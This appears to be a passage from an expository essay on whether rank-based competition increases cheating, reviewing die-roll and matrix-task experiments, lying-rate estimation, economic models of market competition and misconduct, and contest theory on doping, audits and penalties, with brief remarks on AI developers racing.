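# Does Competition Increase Cheating? Evidence from Tournament Experiments and the Field, and What It Says about the AI Race

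## What a tournament is and how cheating is measured

Two people each roll a die in private and report a number, and whoever reports the higher number wins a cash prize. Either can report a three as a six without any risk, and each knows the other can too. Economists and psychologists have run games like this for well over a decade to find out whether people cheat more when their pay depends on beating someone than when it depends only on their own result. Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2021), in *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating*, ran a similar game in which the members of each pair reported 24 private rolls. In some pairs the higher total won, while in others each person earned money for their own points.

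Sales contests, promotions, grant competitions and sport all reward people by rank, so whether competition increases cheating matters for much of working life. People also ask this about AI companies, because a handful of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) compete to be first, and the leader may get much of the reward in customers, investment and standing. If pay by rank makes people misreport their results, a developer under similar pressure might overstate its safety test results or skip the tests, and outsiders would often have no way to check.

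### Pay by rank and pay per unit

A tournament, or contest, is a pay scheme that rewards people for their rank against others, not their absolute performance. The standard economic model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Their prototype is a tennis match, where the organiser sets the winner's prize and the loser's smaller prize beforehand, and the margin of victory doesn't affect either. They used the model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. The large salary works as a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work, rather than reflecting a sudden increase in the new president's skills. The usual comparison is a piece rate, which pays people for each unit they produce, regardless of what others do.

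The prize spread is the difference between the winner's and the loser's reward. Necker and Paetzel (2022), in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, gave the winner of each two-person contest €7.50 and the loser €2.50, a spread of €5. Both contestants were sure of €2.50, so only the remaining €5 depended on rank. Economists focus more on the spread than on the size of the top prize because, in Lazear and Rosen's model, the spread determines how much contestants invest in winning, while the level of the prizes affects only whether they enter. In a winner-take-all tournament, only the top-ranked contestant receives a prize. At the other extreme, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, analyse schemes that reward every rank except the last.

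In the die game, moving from a piece rate to a tournament changes more than the money a lie brings. Suppose a person has rolled a three. At €1 per point, reporting a six earns them €3 more and takes nothing from the other member of the pair. Now suppose the pair competes for a single prize of €7, with ties settled by a coin toss, and the rival reports honestly. (An honest pair earns an average of €3.50 each under either scheme.) Reporting the three wins with probability 5/12 and reporting a six wins with probability 11/12, so the lie raises the person's expected earnings by €3.50, not much more than under the piece rate. But the whole gain now comes out of the rival's expected winnings. The tournament also turns a payment into a win or a loss, which some people care about for its own sake.

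Cheating here means improving one's own recorded result by breaking the rules or misreporting. Sabotage means lowering a rival's result. A salesman who invents orders is cheating, and one who hides a colleague's customer list is committing sabotage. Both acts move him up the ranking, but under a piece rate only the invented orders would earn him anything. The two can overlap. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) cites a long-standing claim that Sonny Liston, in a heavyweight title fight against Muhammad Ali, wore gloves treated with a banned substance that irritated Ali's eyes. The paper also counts some legal conduct as sabotage, such as advertising that dwells on a competitor's weak points. The distinction matters because an experiment that lets people damage each other's scores does not show whether they would inflate their own.

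### Four meanings of competition intensity

"More competition" means different things in different studies. The review *Contests and unethical behavior in organizations* (Piest and Schreck, 2020) found that some researchers use the word "competition" for the contest itself, others for any situation in which one person's success is another's failure, and others for the number of rivals. Competition intensity, meaning how strongly reward depends on beating others, can rise in at least four ways.

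In a simple tournament, two people compete for prizes of €7.50 and €2.50. Changing the prizes to €10 and nothing doubles the prize spread without changing the total payment. If ten people compete for five high prizes and five low ones, there are more contestants, but half of them still win. If the same ten people compete for one high prize, only a tenth of them win. Tournaments also differ in how closely matched the contestants are. Two people of equal skill each have an even chance of winning, whereas a strong contestant is very likely to beat a weak one. Necker and Paetzel varied something like closeness when they matched first-round winners with each other, and losers with each other, instead of drawing opponents at random.

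Experimenters can easily change two of these four at once. Adding eight people to a two-person contest for a single prize raises the number of contestants and cuts the share of winners from a half to a tenth, so a change in cheating could come from either. The four also may not all affect cheating in the same direction, so "competition increases cheating" is too loose a description of a result about one of them.

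### Measuring cheating against a known score

Experimenters measure cheating in two main ways. One is a real-effort task, in which participants do work such as solving mazes, recognising coins or searching grids of numbers, and then report their own scores. The experimenter can compare each reported score with a record of the true one.

Necker and Paetzel used a grid task of this sort, known as the matrix task. Each participant received a sheet with 20 grids of 12 numbers (such as 4.96) and had five minutes to find, in each grid, the only two numbers that add up to exactly 10. Participants counted the grids they had solved, put the sheet in an envelope, and then typed their score into a computer. The experimenters chose this order so that anyone who inflated their score could pretend to have misremembered it. They had also told participants that the envelopes would stay closed for at least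 two weeks. Two assistants later marked the sheets independently, and a third settled their disagreements. Necker and Paetzel measured cheating as the number of grids a person had claimed but not solved.

With this method, researchers can see who cheated and by how much, and can separate false output from real output. But some over-reports are honest mistakes, and critics of the matrix task have said that it confuses these with cheating. Necker and Paetzel reply that their participants marked their own work in every treatment, so mistakes cannot explain differences between treatments, and that their results held when they treated anyone who over-reported by a single grid as honest. That seems a reasonable defence of comparisons between treatments, provided that the pay scheme does not itself make people careless. It is a weaker defence of any estimate of how common cheating is overall.

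Effort is a harder problem because pay by rank often makes people work more, and a person who has solved 15 grids has only five left to lie about. Necker and Paetzel found that effort and cheating are substitutes for an individual, so a tournament could increase the temptation to cheat but show little extra cheating, because the contestants earned more of their points. Participants may also cheat less if they suspect that someone will eventually look at the written record.

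### Measuring cheating from a group's totals

In a die-roll task, the experimenters have no record of what each person rolled. In the original version, from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), students in Zurich rolled a die at the end of another experiment and received as many Swiss francs as the number they reported, except that a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions invited students to keep rolling, ostensibly to check that the die was fair, so the face showing when they reported was not evidence of their first roll.

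Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied in this task, but an honest group would report each number about one time in six. Of the 389 first-time participants, 35% reported a five, the best-paid result, so some of them clearly had not rolled it.

The usual estimate of how many people lied needs two quantities. Let R be the share of people who report the good result, and p the probability that an honest person would have it to report. Then

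estimated share of liars = (R − p) / (1 − p).

The numerator is the share of people who report a good result minus the share expected by chance. The denominator is the share expected to get a bad result, since only they have a reason to lie. Suppose 120 people roll a die, and a five or a six earns €10 while any other number earns nothing. The chance of a good roll, p, is 1/3, so about 40 people should get a good roll and 80 a bad one. If 60 people report a good roll, R is 1/2, and the formula gives (1/2 − 1/3) / (2/3), or 25%. About 20 of the 80 people with bad rolls seem to have lied.

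As Hugh-Jones (2019) explains in *True lies*, the estimate describes people's willingness to lie more than the number of lies told, because a person who would lie after a bad roll tells the truth after a good one. In the example, 30 of the 120 people (25%) would have lied after a bad roll, and about 20 of them got one.

The formula rests on two assumptions, which Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018) explain in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*. One is that nobody lies downward by reporting a bad result after seeing a good one. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi thought a few people might do this to look credible, but it appears to be very rare. A research team that used a die with a hidden transmitter told Garbarino and colleagues that it had found under-reporting in only 9 of 2,880 cases.

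The other assumption, that the group's actual luck matched its expected luck, causes more trouble. In an honest group of 120, the number of good rolls would fall between 30 and 50 about 19 times in 20, so 60 good reports are strong evidence of lying. If six of 12 people reported a good roll, the formula would again give 25%, yet 12 honest people would roll six or more good rolls about 18% of the time. In very small groups, the estimated share of liars can even be negative. Hugh-Jones notes that this happens if one of three coin-tossers reports the winning side.

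Garbarino and colleagues proposed a correction for this, but Hugh-Jones found in simulations that the correction's 95% confidence intervals contained the true share of liars only 71% of the time. He recommends standard statistical methods, which he says work well enough with at least 100 people. But by his calculation, an experiment with 100 people would detect lying about 81% of the time if a quarter of them were liars, and only 21% of the time if a tenth were. Comparing a tournament with a piece rate is even harder, because chance affects the rolls in both groups.

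The formula also misses small lies. In the invented example, it would not detect a person who rolled a one and reported a four, since neither number pays. In the Zurich experiment, 27% of first-time participants reported a four, the second-best result. That is well above the one in six expected from honest reports, which suggests that some people lied without claiming the maximum. Researchers therefore look at the whole distribution of reports, or the average report, as well as the share who claim the best result.

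A die roll involves no skill, so the method also avoids the problem with effort, which is why Benistant and colleagues chose it. Their participants could not work harder in the tournament, suppose that their rival was more able, or feel that they had earned the prize. The drawback is that the task is less like ordinary life, where people often cheat to make up for work they have not done and run some risk of being caught. Neither method is clearly better, and a finding that appears in both kinds of task deserves more trust than one that appears in a single kind.

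### Comparing groups

Either measure gives the amount of cheating under one pay scheme. To learn whether rank pay increases cheating, experimenters have to compare people paid by rank with people paid a piece rate. People who choose jobs with sales contests may already be less honest, or more in need of money, than those who avoid them, so experimenters use a lottery to decide who enters the tournament and who works for a piece rate. With this random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance in honesty, skill and everything else except how they are paid. If one group cheats more than chance can explain, the pay scheme is the likely cause.

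Different experiments count cheating in different units, such as grids, coins or points on a die. Cohen's d puts their results on a common scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. If people over-report by two grids on average under a piece rate and by three in a tournament, and the standard deviation is five grids, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

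When d is 0.2, the two groups overlap heavily. If over-reporting follows a bell curve, a random person from the tournament will over-report more than a random person from the piece-rate group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

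## The argument that market competition erodes ethical conduct, and the replies

Long before researchers used die-roll tasks to study cheating, people worried that competition would erode ethics, mostly among firms competing for customers. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) proposed an economic mechanism for this that works even if nobody is especially greedy. Later models reach different conclusions because they differ in a few assumptions about prices, profits and the owner's conscience.

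### How cheaper rivals wear down a scrupulous owner

Shleifer assumes that the owner of a firm values ethical conduct and will give up some income for it. He also assumes that ethical conduct is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer and less as they get poorer. Suppose a rival lowers its costs by adopting a practice that most people condemn. The rival can then charge less, so other firms have to cut their prices or lose customers, and the owner's income falls. She then spends less on ethical conduct, and at some point she adopts the practice too. That pushes prices down further and puts the next owner under the same pressure.

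In an invented example, two workshops each sell 1,000 shirts a month at €10. A shirt costs €8 to make, so each owner earns €2,000 a month. Either could save €1.50 a shirt, and so earn €3,500 a month, by bribing a customs officer to overlook the tariff on imported cloth. Both refuse, which costs each of them €1,500 a month.

Then the first owner starts paying bribes and cuts her price to €8.50. If the second owner keeps his price at €10, he loses his customers. If he matches her price honestly, he makes 50 cents a shirt, or €500 a month. If he also bribes the officer, he makes €2,000. Honesty still costs him €1,500 a month, but his honest profit has fallen from €2,000 to €500. If he needs €1,000 a month to live on, he will pay the bribe. If the first owner lowers her price again, to €7.90, he would lose 10 cents on every shirt by matching it honestly, so he has to bribe or close.

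Once both workshops pay bribes and charge €8.50, each owner earns €2,000 a month, the same as when both were honest, and the whole saving goes to the customers. This is why Shleifer thinks that people who blame such practices on greed overlook the role of competition.

The example contains two separate pressures. At €8.50 the second owner could stay honest but is less willing to pay for it. At €7.90 staying honest would put him out of business, so his willingness hardly matters. Shleifer relies on both pressures, and the replies to him treat them very differently.

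### Corruption and earnings manipulation

Shleifer applies the argument to child labour, corruption, high executive pay, the manipulation of company earnings and commercial activity by universities. For corruption, he distinguishes bribes that cut a firm's costs from those that raise them. An official who takes money to let a firm underpay its taxes lowers the firm's costs, so the practice spreads through a competitive market, and neither party has any reason to report it. An official who demands extra money for a permit the firm is already entitled to raises its costs and gives it a reason to complain.

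Competition between firms should therefore spread only the bribes that cut a firm's costs, yet bribes that don't are also common. Shleifer's explanation is that officials compete too, for posts. In some countries senior officials auction off posts that come with opportunities for bribes, and honest candidates cannot afford them. This explanation may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory can now account for either kind of bribe.

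Earnings manipulation is closer to the misreporting that experimenters study. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, companies competed for investors' money, and those that reported faster growth had higher share prices. A high share price let a company buy other companies with its own shares, attract staff with stock options and raise new money cheaply. Some companies needed a high share price to survive. Young technology firms paid their running costs by selling shares, and established firms with low share prices risked takeover by rivals with inflated ones.

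Shleifer cites research showing that companies reported especially good earnings just before making acquisitions and just before their executives exercised stock options. He takes this as evidence that the companies were deliberately misleading shareholders. The timing around acquisitions fits his account of competition, but ordinary greed would explain the timing around stock options at least as well.

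He doubts that appeals to conscience can do much against this pressure. They work best on organisations with money to spare, such as Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand, or the wealthiest universities. He expects little more from regulation where the state enforces it poorly. Customers and investors may eventually punish bad conduct, but by then the honest firms may have gone out of business.

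Shleifer's counterargument uses the same assumption, that people are willing to give up more income to act ethically as they get richer. He regards competition as the fundamental source of innovation and growth, so it should improve conduct by making the whole society richer. Richer societies also spend more on enforcing laws. He adds that growth tends to change what people consider ethical, away from tribal loyalties and towards cooperation with outsiders. He therefore expects competition to promote ethical conduct in the long run, but he doesn't estimate how long that takes, and the eventual improvement doesn't help honest businesses that have to close in the meantime.

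### "If I don't, someone else will"

The shirt-maker's excuse is that refusing would be unaffordable, but an arms dealer who sells to a dictator says that refusing would change nothing, because the dictator would buy the weapons elsewhere. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this second excuse the replacement logic and find versions of it among doctors who overprescribe opioids and banks that sell toxic products.

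The excuse assumes that the supplier has scruples but would lose business by acting on them, that it cares about the consequences of its conduct, and that its customers prefer the worse conduct. Customers may prefer it because the harm falls on outsiders, because they are giving in to a short-term craving, or because the supplier has misled them.

Dewatripont and Tirole show that tougher competition need not make conduct worse, even though it lets customers leave a scrupulous supplier more easily. Suppose a private clinic has 1,000 patients, some of whom want sick notes they have no right to, and refusing these notes puts patients off as much as raising the fee by €1 would. At first patients rarely switch clinics, so refusing drives away 50 of them. The clinic makes €20 on each patient, so refusing costs it €1,000.

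Suppose switching becomes much easier, so that refusing drives away 200 patients. Easier switching also forces clinics to lower their fees, and with these numbers the most profitable margin falls from €20 to €5 per patient. Losing 200 patients then costs the clinic €1,000, the same as before, so an owner who accepted that loss under weak competition will still accept it under strong competition. Critics of competition have in mind the €4,000 the clinic would lose if its margin stayed at €20.

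The general proof is short. Let a stand for how ethically the firm behaves, c(a) for its cost per unit, and φ(a) for the price cut that would make up for conduct its customers dislike. W(a) is the benefit to society per unit sold, and α is the weight the owner gives to that benefit relative to profit. Suppose the firm behaves slightly better and lowers its price just enough to keep all its customers. On each unit it loses c′(a) in higher costs and φ′(a) in price, while the owner values the improvement at αW′(a). The best level of conduct is the one at which gain and loss are equal:

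αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Both sides of the equation apply to every unit sold, so the number of units cancels out. The equation doesn't depend on how many rivals the firm has or how readily its customers switch. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the irrelevance result. In their model, how ethically a profitable firm behaves depends on the values of its owners, customers, workers and investors, not on the intensity of competition.

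### The assumptions behind the irrelevance result

The result depends on three assumptions, of which flexible prices are the most important. If a regulator fixes the clinic's fee, its margin stays at €20 when switching becomes easier, and refusing the notes really does cost €4,000. The clinic cannot attract patients with a lower fee, so it competes by being lax. Fixed prices have the opposite effect when customers value good conduct, because firms then compete by behaving better. (A contest with prizes set beforehand resembles the fixed-fee clinic, in that extra rivals do not shrink the prize.)

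The owner must also care about harm in proportion to sales, so that 1,000 false sick notes weigh a thousand times as much as one. Some people think it wrong to issue false notes, whatever the number. For them, Dewatripont and Tirole find that competition worsens conduct if it increases each firm's sales, and improves conduct if new firms enter and each one sells less. This is because the money at stake changes with sales while the wrong stays the same size.

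Finally, the cost of behaving better must rise in proportion to output. Paying for properly taxed cloth fits this assumption, but a safety test that costs the same however many units a firm sells does not, because a firm that loses sales to new rivals pays more per unit for it.

### Firms that cannot afford their scruples

Even with flexible prices, a firm cannot keep selling below cost, as the honest shirt-maker would have to do to compete with a rival charging €7.90. Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for such firms and for non-profits, which have to price at cost. Where customers prefer the worse conduct and competition is intense, every supplier in their model ends up close to the standard of the least scrupulous for-profit firm. A single for-profit firm entering a market of non-profits is enough to cause this. The ethical suppliers stay in business because they care about the total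 harm done in the market, and serving some customers slightly more ethically than the rival would does more good than losing them all. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that governments should protect these suppliers from for-profit rivals and leave competition policy unchanged elsewhere.

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, think the exception matters more than the rule, since real firms have to break even. They extended the analysis to customers who value good conduct and found that the owner's scruples count for less as the pressure to break even grows. In some cases at the competitive limit, only the customers' values still affect what firms do. They also point out that a standard of conduct can be low even if competition doesn't affect it. The standard will be lower if people show less moral concern when they shop than they actually have. As evidence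 for this possibility, Ponthière and Stevens cite Falk and Szech's disputed mouse-market experiment, among other work.

Ponthière and Stevens see a striking contradiction between the irrelevance result and Shleifer's argument. Much of it comes from how each treats the owner's income. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the owner trades profit against harm at a fixed rate, so she will pay as much to avoid a given harm when she is poor as when she is rich. If the shirt-maker would give up €1,500 a month to stay honest when that left him with €2,000, he would still do so when it left him with €500. In Shleifer's argument, he would not do so at the lower income. Shleifer's argument is strong when a firm is close to failing, because Dewatripont and Tirole accept that owners can put survival before scruples. His claim about firms that are earning less but still comfortably in profit is much easier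 to dispute, because it assumes that richer people are more willing to pay for ethics.

### A model with a regulator

Thanassoulis (2021), in *Competition and Misconduct*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), calls the claim that wealthier people are more ethical "debatable". He starts from two British scandals that suggest opposite conclusions about whether competition encourages misconduct. Firms mis-sold mortgage default insurance, known as PPI, in a market with 6,619 active firms, while the banks that rigged the LIBOR interest rate belonged to a panel of 7 to 18.

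In his model, firms set their prices, customers choose between them, and each firm then decides in private how far to exploit its customers. A regulator may catch the firm and confiscate a share of its profits, and serious misconduct is easier to catch. The firm weighs the money it can make from exploitation against the owner's conscience and the expected fine. Losing customers to a new rival shrinks all three in proportion, so on its own it doesn't change the firm's decision. A change in the profit margin does change it, because a firm with a high margin has more to lose if the regulator catches it.

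Suppose that each euro a firm takes from a customer through misconduct raises its chance of conviction by two percentage points, and that conviction costs it all its profit. Suppose also that the owner feels guilt equivalent to losing 20 cents for each euro taken. If the firm earns €30 per customer honestly, it does best by taking another €5 through misconduct. If its honest margin falls to €10, it does best by taking €15, and if the margin rises to €40, it does best by taking nothing.

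The effect of competition then depends on how firms change their prices when new rivals arrive. In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, they cut prices to win customers back, so margins fall and misconduct rises. Firms in a niche market instead raise prices for the loyal customers who remain, which increases margins and reduces misconduct. He gives credit cards as an example of a niche market, because interest rates stayed far above the banks' cost of funds even though hundreds of banks issued cards.

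Some kinds of misconduct also provoke immediate revulsion, which Thanassoulis models as a fixed cost of doing any wrong. Markets with many small firms then have no misconduct, because no single firm can gain enough to outweigh that cost, and in a mass market misconduct is most likely when the number of firms is moderate. He conjectures that money laundering provokes this reaction and mis-selling does not, but admits the classification is an open question. Until it is settled, the model is too flexible, because a researcher can explain almost any pattern afterwards by choosing the category that fits.

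### Predictions to test

Shleifer's argument and Dewatripont and Tirole's model disagree most clearly about firms that are comfortably in profit. Suppose every firm in an industry has to pay more rent, while the number of rivals and the ease of switching stay the same. Shleifer's argument implies more misconduct, because the owners are poorer. Dewatripont and Tirole's model implies no change unless some firms can no longer cover their costs. Shleifer's argument also implies that practices that save money should spread faster under competition than practices that don't, and that firms with strong brands or large endowments should resist misconduct longest. The second prediction is a weak test, because campaigners probably watch famous firms more closely.

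Dewatripont and Tirole predict little relation between competition and conduct where similar firms set their own prices. Where prices are fixed, they expect competition to worsen conduct if customers benefit from misconduct and improve it if customers object. They also expect non-profits to lower their standards when for-profit firms enter their market. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, which links competition to illegally lenient vehicle emissions tests, similarly argues that the risk of misconduct is greatest where firms cannot compete freely on price.

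To test Thanassoulis's model, a researcher would first have to measure whether margins rise or fall when rivals enter, and then check whether misconduct moves in the opposite direction. A study that pooled markets where margins rise with markets where they fall could find no average effect, even if competition had a large effect in each. That result would wrongly appear to support Dewatripont and Tirole.

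Competition may also be associated with better conduct overall. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, found that firms facing greater competitive threats had fewer violations, and that stakeholders reacted more strongly to violations where competition was greater. Shleifer had considered this kind of pressure but thought it would usually come too late.

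## When theory predicts cheating in a contest

In a contest with fixed prizes, rivals change each contestant's chance of winning and how much a lie improves that chance, whereas in the models of market competition they affect a firm's conduct mainly by changing its prices and profits.

### The cheating condition

For a contestant who weighs only money, conscience and the risk of punishment, cheating pays if

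(gain in the chance of winning) × (prize spread) > moral cost + expected penalty.

The moral cost is the sum of money that would make up for the guilt. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that follows. In *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests*, Wu (2019) traces both factors to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime.

Suppose a sales contest pays €1,000 to the better of two salesmen and €400 to the other. If inventing an order raises one man's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the lie is worth 20% of the €600 difference, or €120. Suppose also that the guilt would be as bad for him as losing €50, and that there is a 10% chance his manager will find out and fine him €500, which adds an expected cost of €50. The total cost is €100, so he cheats. If the prizes differed by only €450, the lie would be worth €90 and he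 would stay honest. Some people also value winning beyond the money, and *Lying in competitive environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2024) treats this desire to win separately from the cash incentive.

The left side of the condition comes from Lazear and Rosen's 1981 tournament model, in which each contestant's result is the sum of effort and luck. Contestants work harder until the burden of one more unit of effort equals its expected gain, which is the prize spread multiplied by the rise in their chance of winning. That rise is small when luck matters a lot, because one extra sale then seldom decides the contest. The same calculation applies to cheating, because an organiser who sees only the results will count an invented sale the same as a real one.

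Gilpatric's *Cheating in contests* (2011) added cheating and audits to a tournament of this kind. In his model, as Wu and Bayer describe it in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025), two evenly matched players decide how hard to work and how to cheat.

In theory, whether paying by rank produces more cheating than a piece rate depends on how much each scheme pays. Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, compare schemes with the same average rate. Suppose the winner of a tournament earns €1.50 for each unit reported and the loser €0.50, while the piece rate is €1. A contestant has produced ten units and has an even chance of winning, and claiming an eleventh would raise that chance to 60%. The lie would raise his expected earnings by €2.10 in the tournament, from €10 to €12.10, but by €1 under the piece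 rate. In their model, contestants therefore lie more on average in the tournament. Weaker contestants lie more than stronger ones in the tournament, but ability doesn't affect lying under the piece rate.

### Doping as a prisoner's dilemma

Economists often use doping as an example of cheating in contests. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for €100. A drug guarantees victory over a clean rival, but the guilt and damage to health are as bad for its user as losing €20. If both athletes stay clean, each can expect €50. If only one dopes, that athlete gets a net €80 and the other gets nothing. If both dope, their chances are even again and each can expect a net €30.

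Each athlete is €30 better off doping, whatever the rival does, so both dope, and each ends up €20 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Some models of AI races have a similar structure, in which competitors neglect safety work instead of doping.

Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, argues that the comparison is correct only for evenly matched athletes. Suppose one athlete would win 70% of clean contests, and the drug costs €48. If the underdog dopes, doping too raises the favourite's chance of winning from zero to 70%, which is worth the cost. If the underdog is clean, doping raises it only from 70% to 100%, which isn't. For the underdog, the drug is worth taking only if the favourite is clean. Each could exploit a predictable opponent, so both have to be unpredictable. In Berentsen's equilibrium,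 with these numbers, the favourite dopes 55% of the time and the underdog 45%. The favourite then wins 65% of contests, compared with 70% if both were clean.

This may also explain why, in *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010), the leading player has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, and the trailing player when audits are common. A leader who expects the rival to cheat has a lead to protect, while a trailing player gains most from cheating when the leader is honest.

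### More contestants or fewer winners

In a hypothetical contest, each of n players privately draws a result, which is HIGH with probability 1/3 and otherwise LOW. Everyone then reports a result, the highest report wins a single prize, and a random draw settles ties.

Take a player with a LOW result and one honest rival. If she reports LOW, she can win only by tying with a LOW rival and then winning the draw, which happens a third of the time. If she reports HIGH, she beats a LOW rival and ties with a HIGH one, so she wins 5/6 of the time. The lie raises her chance by a half. With n players and honest rivals, the gain is

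[3 − 3(2/3)ⁿ − (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹] / n.

If all her rivals report HIGH whatever they drew, she cannot win honestly, and lying gives her a chance of 1/n.

| Players | Gain in chance, honest rivals | Gain in chance, all rivals report HIGH | Value of lie, honest rivals, €20 prize | Value of lie, honest rivals, prize of €10 per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | €10.00 | €10.00 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | €11.11 | €16.67 |
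| 6 | 0.43 | 0.17 | €8.68 | €26.05 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | €5.84 | €29.22 |

If rivals are honest, the gain from lying rises slightly from two players to three, because an honest LOW report becomes much less likely to win. In larger groups the gain falls, because a liar probably has to share first place with players who really drew HIGH. A player who would lie for €9 but not for less would therefore lie in a group of two or three but not in a group of six or ten.

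If the prize grows in proportion to the number of players, she would lie in all four groups. As the group grows, the value of the lie rises from €10 to over €29 if her rivals are honest, and stays at €10 if they all report HIGH. Adding contestants can therefore make cheating more or less attractive, depending on the prize and on what contestants expect their rivals to report.

The benefit of lying also depends on the number of winners, and it is greatest when competition is neither very weak nor very strong. Suppose a LOW player competes against nine honest players for prizes of €20 each. Lying raises her chance of winning by 0.29 if there is one prize and by 0.76 if there are four. With nine prizes, the increase is only 0.15, because she would probably win without lying.

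Cartwright and Menezes (2014), in *Cheating to win*, predict this pattern using a model of misreporting in the workplace. In their equilibrium, few people misreport when competition is weak or strong, and misreporting peaks when competition is at a medium level. They say their experiment supports the prediction well. If they are right, a comparison of two levels of competition could find that misreporting increases, decreases or stays the same, depending on where the levels fall relative to the peak.

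The peak in the invented example depends on players expecting each other to be honest. With nine prizes, a player who expects everyone else to report HIGH raises her chance of a prize from 0 to 0.90 by lying. The same contest could end with most players honest or most lying. Curry and Mongrain (2009), in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments*, point out that this can happen because the gain from cheating depends on how many others cheat. They find that the problem is smaller if the organiser gives a disqualified winner's prize to the best honest performer.

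### When rivals discourage fabrication

*Competition for publication-based rewards* (Felgenhauer, 2024) describes a case in which competition makes faking results, the worst kind of cheating, less attractive. A researcher needs a publication to get a job. He can run experiments in private and submit only a favourable result, or fake one at a cost. Faking guarantees publication, while experiments may all fail. With competition, a second researcher working on a different claim wants the same job, so a publication no longer guarantees it.

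Suppose the job is worth 100 to the researcher, faking costs him 45, and a series of experiments costs 10 and succeeds 60% of the time. Without a rival, faking brings him 55 and experimenting 50, so he fakes. If a rival cuts his chance of getting the job after publishing to 70%, faking brings him 25 and experimenting 32, so he experiments. The rival reduces the return to faking by 30 but the return to experimenting by only 18, because faking always leads to a publication and experiments sometimes fail. In Felgenhauer's model, competition never makes a researcher switch from experimenting to faking.

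Competition also leads researchers to give up sooner after failures, which makes the published results more reliable. Suppose claims are true half the time, and each experiment gives the right answer 75% of the time. If the researcher runs one experiment, an editor who publishes every favourable result makes the right decision 75% of the time. If the researcher instead runs up to five experiments, stops at the first favourable result and hides the failures, the editor is right only 62% of the time, by Felgenhauer's formula.

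The argument holds only if the reward stays the same size as more people pursue it. Felgenhauer accepts that if a general slump makes jobs scarce, an academic post may be worth more, and faking may become more attractive. He compares one researcher with two and leaves contests to publish first for future work. That omission is a serious limit when applying the model to a race, because a researcher who keeps experimenting may lose to one who fakes a result today.

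### Audits and penalties

According to Wu and Bayer, Gilpatric's main finding about enforcement is that an organiser deters cheating better by deciding whether to audit everyone or nobody than by deciding separately, at random, whether to audit each contestant.

An invented example suggests one reason. Two players compete for €100. Without audits, a player whose rival cheats has a 50% chance of winning if she cheats too and a 30% chance if she doesn't. Each player has a 20% chance of being audited, and an audit always detects cheating. The organiser disqualifies cheats and gives the prize to whoever is left. Against a cheating rival, an honest player earns €44 on average, partly because an audit sometimes removes the rival. If the organiser audits the players separately, she earns €48 on average by cheating, since she may escape an audit when he doesn't. If the organiser instead audits both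 or neither, with the same average number of audits, cheating earns her only €40 because any audit that catches him also catches her.

Dutcher and colleagues cite Gilpatric's model and one by Ryvkin (2013) as finding that cheating is more common in larger contests. In the HIGH and LOW contest with a fixed prize, the gain from lying mostly fell as the number of contestants grew. But disqualification also becomes a weaker threat in a large contest, because someone who would almost certainly have lost has little to forfeit.

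Disqualification alone deters a LOW player with no conscience and honest rivals from lying if the chance of detection is at least 60% with two players, or 99% with ten. If the organiser also fines every detected liar an amount equal to the prize, a 27% chance is enough with two players and 23% with ten. Wu and Bayer similarly describe Ryvkin's model as showing that penalties are especially important in large tournaments. A fixed fine still deters less as the prize grows. O'Sullivan's *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests* avoids this by setting sanctions as a proportion of the prizes, at a level that always allows an equilibrium in which both athletes stay clean.

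These calculations assume that the organiser will carry out the audits. *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) drops that assumption. In its model, a controller pays for each test of a winner and benefits only from catching a cheat, so if nobody cheated, testing would stop and cheating would return. In equilibrium, the share of winners who cheat equals the cost of a test divided by the controller's reward for catching a cheat. If a test costs 10% of the reward, 10% of winners cheat, and a harsher penalty reduces the number of tests rather than the amount of cheating.

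Under one proposal, the controller asks the loser whether the winner cheated, and tests only after an accusation. A cheat who loses has good reason to think the winner cheated too, and with the right rewards he will say so. If penalties are large enough, cheating falls and the controller needs fewer tests.

In some models, stricter enforcement backfires. *Cheating in contests* (2016), a different paper from Gilpatric's of the same title, finds that closer monitoring or a smaller prize can increase doping when athletes use drugs as a substitute for legal effort. *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests* shows that banning all misconduct may not minimise it. One plausible reason is that a contestant who faces disqualification for a trivial breach has little more to lose from a serious one.

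### Punishing managers as well as contestants

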